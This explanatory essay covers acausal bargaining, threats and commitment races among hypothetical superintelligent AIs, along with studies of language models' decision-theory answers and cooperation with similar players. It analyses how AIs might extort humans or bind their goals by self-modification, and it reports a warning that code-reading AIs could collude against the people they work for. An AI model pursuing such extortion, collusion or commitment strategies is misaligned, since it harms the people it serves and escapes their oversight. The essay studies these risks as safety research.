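A more serious problem is that another AI could offer a better deal. In the 2022 discussion, a reader imagined people refusing to release a paperclip-making AI unless it promised them half the universe. If it refuses, they will turn to a second AI, which makes staples. The two AIs could agree that the first will refuse and that the second, once free, will fill three-quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. The paperclip AI then gets three-quarters instead of half, the staple AI gets a quarter instead of nothing, and people get nothing.

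Bids from other branches are less likely to crowd people out. Soares suggested that an AI in another failed branch might offer two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples. Matolcsi pointed out that an AI that values every planet equally would lose by making this offer, unless its own planets were poorly suited to staples. Humans would give up far more than one planet for Earth because people live on it. Another bidder would need a special interest in Earth to outbid them.

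A misaligned AI can also accept several offers at once. If it gives up a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare people, it has plenty left to make corkscrews, which was Soares's example when asking why anyone simulating the AI would reward kindness to humans instead of something else. The offers would cancel only if somebody were willing to give up about as much to have humanity destroyed. It is harder to see who in another branch would gain from that than who would oppose an AI that threatens people into helping it, since the AI's competitors would like to deter its helpers with threats of their own.

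One commenter tested this by considering other species that might have evolved. Perhaps the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a species that built an AI aligned with its own values, while humans have only a 0.01% chance. An AI choosing whom to please might then do better to please the crocodiles' successor. By the same logic, people should already be treating crows well in case a civilisation of crows would reward them. Matolcsi thought the cases differed because some of the people running the future would remember having feared for their families, whereas no crow had ever planned to reward primates for sparing crows.

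Rival simulators do undermine a more ambitious part of Matolcsi's plan. He had proposed offering guaranteed survival to AIs that want only to survive or to finish some limited task, and asking for the whole universe in return. An AI that gives so much to whoever might be simulating it would attract many simulators, including later versions of itself, with different demands. Matolcsi agreed in the comments that this part was less likely to work than he had thought.

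### Whether anyone would keep the bargain

People who promise to hand over resources are afraid for their lives, but they will be safe by the time they have to keep the promise. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all the money they ever earn on comic books, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a solemn vow to spend a hundred-millionth of a fortune on toys. His critic was unconvinced, arguing that small sums mean little to rich people today because they run out of good uses for money, whereas future people who want to create as much good as possible would have a use for every planet.

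Another participant cared only about the world that turns out to be real. Once such a person learns that their branch has succeeded, they have no reason to give up resources for people in branches they regard as merely possible. The bargain can still work despite this uncertainty if people offer more, but they would have to offer a hundred times as much if people in only one in a hundred successful branches would follow through.

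Several commenters also warned against binding promises, because an agent that commits itself to acausal deals may be open to blackmail. Matolcsi agreed, and finally promised to remember how frightening the period before success had been, to argue for a scheme of this kind, and to spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, provided no serious new objection had appeared.

The AI might break its side too. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since people could not punish it for cheating. Matolcsi's plan is for the AI to alter itself while it still doubts whether it is real, so that it cannot break the deal later. To do this, the AI would need to know how to change its own goals reliably, which amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself.

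### Merging goals

The rivals might do better to adopt a common goal than to haggle over each planet. Scott Alexander called this a "values handshake" in *The Hour I First Believed*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his example, an AI from Earth wants paperclips and one from the Andromeda galaxy wants thumbtacks. Both know that the Earth AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They can avoid the war by replacing themselves with a single AI that turns the universe into 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

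The merged AI can also use each resource for whatever it suits best. Suppose one galaxy can yield two units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and another galaxy the reverse. If the two AIs split each galaxy in half, each AI gets 1.5 units of what it wants. The merged AI can make two units of each product.

But a goal that fixes the proportions of the two products differs from one that maximizes their weighted sum. With weights of 60 for paperclips and 40 for thumbtacks, the merged AI uses the second galaxy for thumbtacks, since 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. With weights of 70 and 30, it makes only paperclips in both galaxies, and the thumbtack AI would have been better off with almost any treaty. If all matter suits both products equally, even a slight difference in weights gives everything to one side.

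Alexander extends the idea to AIs in different universes that can predict each other but never meet. One AI might spare a small civilisation if another turns an uninhabited star into paperclips in return. He suggests that adopting an average of their goals would be more efficient for all such AIs. The essay, which Slate Star Codex published for April Fools' Day, ends half in jest with a being that resembles both God and the moral law.

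A merger would simplify the engineer's choice between two laboratories. If A₁ and A₂ would each adopt the same merged goal after winning, the outcome would be much the same whichever laboratory succeeded, and A₂ would have less reason to penalise people who had helped A₁. The engineer could still affect the outcome if the weight of each AI's original goal in the merger depended on that AI's chance of winning.

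However, an AI that has already won needs a reason to share. Alexander's answer uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and, on heads, asks for 5 dollars. On tails it would have paid a million dollars, but only to someone who would hand over the 5 dollars on heads. Being willing to pay is worth about 500,000 dollars on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses 5 dollars. Someone who thinks it right to pay anyway may also think that a winning AI should share with the AIs that might have won instead, though CDT gives the winner no reason to do so.

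### Cooperation through correlated decisions

Agents may be able to cooperate without simulating each other or agreeing on terms. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) develops this idea, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. In one example, twenty people who think alike each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others 2 dollars, and anyone who defects gets 5 dollars. If all cooperate, each receives 38 dollars, and if all defect, each receives 5. A person always gets more by defecting if the others' choices stay fixed. But under evidential decision theory (EDT), cooperating has the higher expected payoff if one person's choice to cooperate is strong enough evidence about the others, raising the probability that each of them cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points.

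Oesterheld applies this to agents in distant parts of a very large universe or multiverse. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. Another cares about art and lives where there is already plenty of art, but also much suffering. With the same resources, each can do more for the other's cause than for its own. If they reason alike, an agent that helps the other's cause gains evidence that others are helping its own.

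In a simple model, *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b*ᵤ for its own goal, or a benefit *b*ₒ for each of *k* agents picked at random. If everyone helps others, a given agent can expect to benefit from *n* · *k*/*n*, or *k*, acts of help. Helping is therefore better if

*k* · *b*ₒ > *b*ᵤ

The agent gives its own goal no priority over anybody else's.

Real correlations would be much weaker. Oesterheld thinks that perhaps 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question, but argues that the sheer number of agents makes up for this. If one agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

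This reply works only if many agents share each goal. When all billion agents want different things, the extra help spreads over a billion goals. With a 1% correlation and *k* equal to 1, helping someone else must do more than 100 times as much good as helping oneself. If a million agents share each goal, it needs to do only about 0.01% more good, because the others' actions cause most of the gains and losses to that goal. A handful of possible successors, each treated as a single agent, would resemble the case where everyone wants something different. An aligned AI and a paperclip maximiser would therefore need a much stronger correlation, or unusually large gains from cooperating.

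Cooperation could also backfire if some agents tended to do the opposite of what others did. Oesterheld considers this unlikely on a large scale. If A does the opposite of B, and B does the opposite of C, then A does the same as C, so the agents in a large group cannot all do the opposite of one another. He also sees little reason for evolution to produce many agents that invert the usual reasoning.

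### Setting the weights

When the agents have different resources and goals, they need to decide how much each should help. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility, with weights that give everyone the same gain from cooperating. He illustrates the difficulty with three people who can send each other cake but cannot talk. Player 1 has one strawberry and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally.

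In the table below, each player's less-preferred cake is worth 1 point, and either flavour is worth 1 point to player 3. The second column of scores shows a redistribution that Oesterheld mentions, and the last two show the results of different sets of weights.

| | No exchange | Oesterheld's example | Equal weights | Weights of 2, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4.6 |
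| Player 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |

Equal weights produce the highest total but leave player 3 with nothing, so player 3 should refuse to take part. Weights of 2, 1 and 4 let each player gain about 1.6 points, but maximizing the weighted sum still doesn't determine exactly how to divide the cake. A vanilla cake adds the same amount to the sum whether it goes to player 1 or player 3, and a strawberry cake adds the same amount whether it goes to player 2 or player 3, so the players also need to agree on a division.

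The scores are arbitrary. Giving player 3 three points for every cake describes the same tastes, but equal weights would then give player 3 all the vanilla. Like these players' enjoyment of cake, paperclips and human lives have no common unit, so an AI could present its goal in whatever units gave it the largest share.

Agents might weight each goal by the power of those who hold it, as in the 60–40 merger. Alexander also considers giving weaker agents extra weight, because the strong might have been weak. An AI with a 90% chance of coming to power would prefer weights based on power, and one with a 10% chance would prefer equal weights. Since they cannot talk, each has to guess which rule the other will follow. If the weaker AI wrongly expects equal weights, it may give up half of its universe in the branch where it comes to power and receive only a tenth of the stronger AI's universe in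 the other.

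## Rival AIs that commit early, and the policy of refusing threats

Two possible AIs that have to guess each other's terms face a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose A and B could gain 10 units between them from a deal, such as a merger of their goals. Each can be flexible or insist on 8 units for itself. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

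| | B is flexible | B insists on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A insists on 8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B is certain to insist, A is better off taking 2 than getting nothing. Each AI would therefore like the other to predict that it has already committed to insisting, but if both commit, there is no deal.

Let *p* be the chance that B has committed. Insisting is worth 8(1 − *p*) to A, and being flexible is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so A should insist if *p* is below 60%. If each AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has committed, both insist, and each gets 0 instead of the 4 it expected. A more destructive clash makes them more careful, but both may still insist. If a clash gave each side −10 instead of 0, A should still insist whenever *p* is below 20%.

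### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such incentives could push AIs to commit too early. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and do not care how their situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

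Here, an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, so two AIs that never exist at the same time can still race. Suppose A studies B before choosing its terms and discovers that B will insist. A can then do no better than take 2. If A had committed before looking, B might have discovered A's commitment and taken 2 instead. Thinking longer would help A choose wiser terms, but it would also give A more chances to discover a commitment it has to respect.

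An agent can make many commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which means following whatever policy looked best before it learned the facts of its situation. No real agent can work out everything such a policy implies, so it has to decide how long to think before committing.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Many years later they meet and find that they define bullying differently. One considers the Nash bargaining solution fair, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

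For example, suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 10 units of resources, of which B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, two-thirds of each side's maximum. If each AI has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands total 11.67, and each punishes the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might fail to avoid a commitment race, because the pressure is to commit before thinking the matter through, when the AI may still be less wise than people are about such things. He also doubts that the rarity of serious threats among people is much comfort, since an AI could bind itself just by changing its code and might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until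 her parents gave her candy, and fortunately she had no way to bind herself to do it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to avoid them, while other writers on LessWrong doubt that a good general solution exists even in theory.

An AI could keep the right to withdraw its commitment if it finds that a rival has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knows this has a reason to demand more, which favors making the commitment unconditional. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's plans and reconsider. Its author concedes that the delay could start new races. It also requires the rivals to follow a common procedure, which AIs in separate branches cannot do.

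### Accept trades and ignore threats

In 2010, LessWrong members discussed a captive AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper unless the keeper lets it out. Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that the correct policy was to ignore all threats of blackmail but respond to offers that benefit both sides. He added that he did not yet know how to derive this policy.

The later paper on functional decision theory derives it for a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do a million dollars of damage to her and to her victim if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her 1,000 dollars within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. The victim's payoff comes first:

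| | Blackmailer runs the program | Blackmailer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's policy is to pay | −1,000, +1,000 | 0, 0 |
| Victim's policy is to refuse | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, 0 |

The blackmailer would lose a thousand times more by misjudging the victim than she would gain by being right, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. Being known to refuse therefore saves the victim 1,000 dollars. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory nevertheless pay once the program is running, like the AI threatened with a computer virus. Both would pay to bind themselves beforehand to refuse, but a follower of functional decision theory refuses without having to bind itself.

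Prediction errors limit the policy. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. Refusing then loses *e* × 1,000,000 dollars on average, and paying loses 1,000, so refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09% the average loss from refusing is 900 dollars, and the theory recommends refusing even to a victim who already holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer made a mistake. At 0.11% it recommends paying. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip.)

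Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is an odd conclusion. The victim with the letter loses a million dollars because of a policy that benefits people in her position who never received a letter. They have had trouble persuading academic philosophers. One philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal recommended major revisions, and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the paper's account seems both wrong and badly defended.

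The blackmailer needs to be so sure that her victim will give in only because carrying out the threat would ruin her. In Clifton's figures, the threatener gains 5 if the victim gives in and loses 2 if it carries out the threat after a refusal, so it should threaten anyone who is more than 29% likely to give in. If it would lose almost nothing by following through, as might be true of an AI with vast resources, even a small chance would be enough. An agent that wants to avoid threats from such an AI has to be known to refuse them very reliably.

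### Threateners who commit regardless

The blackmailer predicts her victim and then decides. A threatener could also commit to threatening everyone, whatever it predicts. With Clifton's figures, and the victim's payoff first:

| | Threatens only those who would give in | Threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Victim gives in | −5, +5 | −5, +5 |
| Victim always refuses | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |

This has the same structure as the game of chicken. The victim should refuse a threatener that responds to its policy and give in to a stubborn one that doesn't. The threatener should leave a firm refuser alone, but it gains if its own firmness persuades the victim to give in. The threatener therefore has the same reason to be stubborn as the victim has to refuse, and if both act on it they end up in the bottom right-hand cell. With these payoffs, refusing is the better policy if the chance of meeting a stubborn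 threatener is below 50%.

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* had the same argument about the baron and the countess. One asked what stopped the countess from committing never to pay. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, because a later commitment cannot change what the other side will do. Someone else objected that "first" has no meaning for a program, because its code already fixes how it will respond to everything, and the only event is the other side discovering this.

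The reader who had raised the question suggested a subtler policy. The countess could give in only to blackmailers who would have blackmailed even someone certain to refuse, and whom nobody had deliberately made that way. Nobody would then gain by becoming a stubborn blackmailer. But the countess would have to know how each blackmailer became stubborn, which would be hard to know about an AI that does not yet exist.

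She might also get help from her brother, an archduke in the post who threatens to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. This works if the baron treats the archduke's plan as fixed, just as she treats the baron's. A possible AI known to punish extortion could protect people in the same way, although it would be making threats of its own.

Some clashes happen because both sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky has described a less rigid policy for these cases in a work of fiction. In his example, one player proposes how to divide 12 units, and the other thinks 6 each is fair. If the proposer demands more than 6, the receiver accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing on average from the higher demand.

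| Proposer demands | Receiver accepts with a probability of | Proposer's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | just under 86% | just under 6 | about 4.3 |
| 8 | just under 75% | just under 6 | about 3 |
| 10 | just under 60% | just under 6 | about 1.2 |

In the case of the two bargaining solutions, B would accept A's demand for 6.67 units almost 75% of the time instead of always going to war. A proposer who knows about this policy has no reason to ask for more than the receiver thinks fair. But the policy doesn't stop a proposer who committed earlier because they wrongly guessed that the receiver would accept anything.

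### The baseline between a threat and a trade

Anyone who refuses threats but accepts trades needs a baseline to tell them apart. In the 2010 discussion, one participant pointed out that an offer to make 100 paperclips can be restated as a threat to make 900 fewer than one could. Another suggested that the baseline be what would happen if neither side tried to influence the other. The first replied that this is only one imaginary situation among many, and that it seems special because people tend to think of doing nothing as the default. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* looks for a definition in how agents spend their resources, with the idea that in the default case they would spend less on things that are merely a means to something else. Its author was unsure how to complete the idea.

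Whether a future AI's demand is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, which is what the AI would have given people if it had no hope of influencing them. Suppose an AI would give 100 to everyone who had helped it and 10 to everyone else. If the baseline is 10 for everyone, this is an offer. If the baseline is 100, it is a threat. If the baseline is 50, it combines an offer of 50 more with a threat of 40 less. A person following Yudkowsky's policy has to know which baseline is correct, although nobody will ever observe the situation that determines it.

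An AI might also change the baseline on purpose. In another example from the discussion, an AI creates a billion beings, tortures them and then offers to stop in exchange for something it wants. If it began the torture in order to bargain, the policy is to refuse. If it simply enjoys torture, a deal to stop benefits both sides, and the policy is to accept. But it might have made itself enjoy torture a billion years earlier in order to have something to bargain with, so the test has to cover its entire history.

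Some agents are also easier to push below the baseline than others. One participant worried that an aligned AI would be at a disadvantage, because any rival could create and torture simulated people on its own territory. Making a paperclip and then melting it leaves a paperclip maximiser no worse off. The participant compared this to a negotiation where one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds one. Yudkowsky's policy implies that neither side should give in, however many hostages there are. That is an adequate answer if the policy deters the hostage-takers, but if it doesn't, the aligned AI has much more to lose.

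### Many threateners

When several possible AIs might make threats, refusing becomes more attractive, even against one that will certainly follow through. In Clifton's figures, giving in to one stubborn threatener loses 5 and refusing loses 10. Suppose *k* other AIs would each demand 5 as well, but only from someone they expect to give in. Giving in to all of them loses 5(1 + *k*), while refusing still loses 10, so refusing is better when *k* is two or more.

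The sceptic in the LessWrong exchange about acausal extortion made this point with the example of the Danegeld, the tribute that English rulers paid to Viking raiders, which encouraged them to come back. Kokotajlo similarly notes that even a child who cares only about consequences won't hand over lunch money if doing so would invite much more bullying. He warns that an AI may lack this reason to refuse if it does not expect to meet others who would take advantage of it.

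The symmetry argument depends on how A's threat compares with B's, but a person who refuses all threats can ignore any difference between them if both AIs leave known refusers alone. This gives the policy of refusal an advantage over the symmetry argument when one demand is clearly more likely than the other.

The policy of refusing threats rests on a premise that is hard for a frightened person to reject. An AI has a reason to threaten people only if its choice depends on how they would respond, and that dependence also gives it a reason not to threaten people who would refuse. By contrast, the idea of a threat does not imply that an equally likely opposite threat exists.

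Both arguments weaken as the punishment grows. In the earlier example, obeying A means a loss of 1, and disobeying means an expected loss of 100. A policy of refusal is better only if it reduces the expected loss by more than 99%, or if giving in to A would attract at least 100 further demands of the same size. Nobody knows whether either condition holds. People may also find it hard to keep to a policy of refusal, and the sceptic was unsure that committing to one was simple.

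The symmetry argument applies more widely than a policy of refusing threats. It also covers offers, such as the one Bostrom's mugger makes, and an AI that would punish people for its own satisfaction without hoping to influence anybody. But refusal is the better-founded response to threats in the strict sense, provided that threateners can tell who would refuse. People who understand future AIs too poorly for a threat to work on them need neither argument.

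### Norms among agents that predict each other

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people who worry about one AI extorting them across time are imagining an unusual case. He expects that an agent able to deal acausally with one distant agent could deal with many at once, and that these agents would settle on shared norms, a state he calls "acausal normalcy".

Stories about acausal trade usually have two civilisations simulating each other, but each simulation would have to contain the other side's simulation, and so on without end. Critch thinks agents would find it much easier to write out arguments about what they would all accept, and he points to results in logic that let such self-referring arguments finish in a few steps. He sees human moral philosophy as having been a rough attempt to do this.

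Critch thinks the most likely norms concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Under these norms, an agent should not cross a boundary without the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, a civilisation should not fill another's surroundings with copies of itself uninvited. Extortion fits badly with such norms, and agents could refuse to trade with those who practise it, much as countries impose embargoes. The sceptic in the LessWrong exchange added that carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than they could have been, so agents with almost any goals would benefit from a norm against threats.

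Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and he says they do not solve the problem of keeping humanity safe. They might also protect only the powerful. The frightened participant in the LessWrong exchange suggested that superintelligent AIs could agree not to harm one another and still be willing to torture humans, just as people use soap without worrying about the microbes it kills. Someone who replied to Critch argued that a weak agent is glad to cooperate instead of being crushed, but an agent that knows it has no equal gains little from cooperation. Even a strong agent might hold back because it cannot be sure nothing stronger exists, but the commenter saw no reason why this uncertainty should fully offset the agent's advantage.

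The objection is serious because embargoes work between agents that have something to offer each other, and people today have almost nothing that a distant superintelligence would miss. A norm that covered people today would depend on enough powerful agents wanting to protect the weak, perhaps because they had once been weak themselves.

### Programs that read each other's code

Critch's claim that agents can reason about each other without an endless regress draws on mathematical work on programs that read each other's code. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) surveys the main results for a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

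A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them, but CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it only in formatting. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots would seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

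They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Suppose the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove the statement, and each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates.

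FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true facts about the programs. Versions that search only for proofs below a length limit also cooperate with their copies if the limit is high enough. Researchers have written proofs of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another family of programs runs the opponent's code and responds to the result, but occasionally acts without running it so that the simulations end.

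These results show that two agents can cooperate in a single encounter even if they are not copies of each other, do not trust each other and have no reputations to protect. The results do not yet establish how much computation this takes, and Levine lists the length of the proofs as an open problem. Levine also warns that AIs with this ability could collude against the people they work for.

The results apply less well to possible successors. FairBot needs to read its opponent's exact code, and an AI that nobody has built has no code. The prisoner's dilemma is also easier than chicken in one respect, because mutual cooperation is the obvious improvement on mutual defection. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and readable code may even help a stubborn agent prove that it won't.

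DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants can read each other's code and still fail to arrange a meeting:

| | Second assistant picks slot 1 | Picks slot 2 | Picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
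| Picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant thinks the other is probably a program that will demand its favourite slot but give way to an opponent that always insists. The best response to such a program is to always insist. If both assistants reason like this, one insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, so no meeting takes place.

### Making a clash less harmful

Rivals that cannot agree on who should give way may still be able to agree on a less harmful way to clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, however the players' representatives would have played the original game.

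In one example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies to back their demands, they fight a devastating war. The countries therefore instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war.

| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on | Actual payoffs without armies |
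|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that a clash now does no damage. Nobody has to estimate how likely a clash was, and neither country gives up any bargaining power. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war was 1 in 16, and the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

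Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if only one disarmed, the other could invade, giving the disarmed country −5 and the invader 5. The argument also assumes that representatives play two games the same way if only the names of the moves differ.

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who maximise expected utility would choose to take part. Their programs first work out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep to their plans. In the meeting example, the assistants could agree to fall back on slot 3 whenever their choices conflict, so each gets 1 instead of 0.

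A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each does at least as well with some program that renegotiates. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which here are slots 1 and 2. Each can therefore count on at least 1, but the method cannot guarantee more.

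A fallback may also encourage recklessness. Once the assistants can fall back on slot 3, each gets 1 whether it gives way to the other's favourite slot or clashes over it, so neither has any reason to give way. Two assistants that would sometimes have met at slot 1 or slot 2, for a total of 4, could end up always meeting at slot 3, for a total of 2. A partner who foresees this might refuse to accept the fallback. The countries avoid the problem because their representatives still act as though a clash would be a disaster.

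For threats, a similar remedy is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose frustration would do no real harm. The AI would respond to threats against this goal just as it would to threats against what it really values. A threatener would then have no reason to prefer the harmful kind of threat, and if it did follow through, little of value would be lost. The AI would probably have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise it would already have made demands when it had much more to lose, or a threatener might already have committed to threatening what it really values. Developers could also accidentally rule out this remedy, for instance by forbidding an AI to ever change its goals.

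## How language models choose when their choices are correlated

Bargains and threats between possible AIs depend on how those AIs would treat predictions and correlated choices. Researchers cannot test future AIs, but they have asked current language models about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent does. They have also had models play games against players described as similar to them.

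### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about such problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers and measure ability, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 measure attitude, for example by asking whether the model itself recommends taking one box. The separation matters because a model that misunderstands a problem may choose EDT's answer by accident.

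The 2024 work found that models with more ability agreed with EDT more often. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, adds that one-boxing rose with general ability too, as measured by a test of academic knowledge and by users' ratings of chatbots. The AI company Anthropic found the same pattern in its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, also reports that models agreed with EDT more often when they had more computing time to think. The ability questions have since become too easy to separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

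"Agreement with EDT" may misdescribe what these models favour. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that this theory agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the theory agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed the theory in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels for what functional decision theory recommends on each question, so these counts rely on the model's own understanding of the theory.

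One of these transcripts concerns XOR blackmail. An agent may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an agent that follows EDT pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, an agent that pays loses $100.5 million on average, because it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, while an agent that refuses loses $1.5 million on average.

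Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also named the paper the problem came from, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, and called refusal the expected answer. The transcript is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do in a situation it had never read about. The same doubt applies to most of these results, because language models' training data includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem.

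Some attitude questions also measure something besides decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on another Anthropic model, gives the example of a question about whether an assistant must warn Alice after noticing that her program will produce an AI that behaves more like a follower of CDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT might also think that Alice doesn't need a warning.

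For the threats in Roko's basilisk, the difference between EDT and functional decision theory matters more than the one between EDT and CDT, because only functional decision theory might lead an AI with complete records to punish people afterwards. But EDT and functional decision theory agree on most of the attitude questions, so a high score for agreement with EDT is weak evidence of whether a model would carry out a threat.

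### Training can change the answers

Even if more capable models lean away from CDT, future AIs may not lean further away from it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, favoured CDT more after reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas between copies of itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

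In these games, cooperating amounts to giving up one point so that the copy gains two. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though the group would do better if everyone cooperated.

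After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and only 2 changed the other way. Kimi never described cooperating with a copy as irrational before training, but did so 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

The experiment used an artificial setting that made the effect easy to produce, and the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training. Developers might also be able to train the tendency away. But the experiment does show that a model's views on decision theory can change without its understanding getting better or worse. If a developer trained an AI mainly by having it compete with copies of itself, the AI might see no point in rewarding or punishing past behavior.

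### Games against a similar player

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when they have points to win. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game between two identical programs. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points, mutual defection earned each player 1, and if only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was "X% similar to yours", meaning similar in how it reasoned about the same strategic problem, and that the other agent could see this too. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples at each value.

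When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the much older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Mentioning it changed most of them:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from 0% to 100%, and became complete somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
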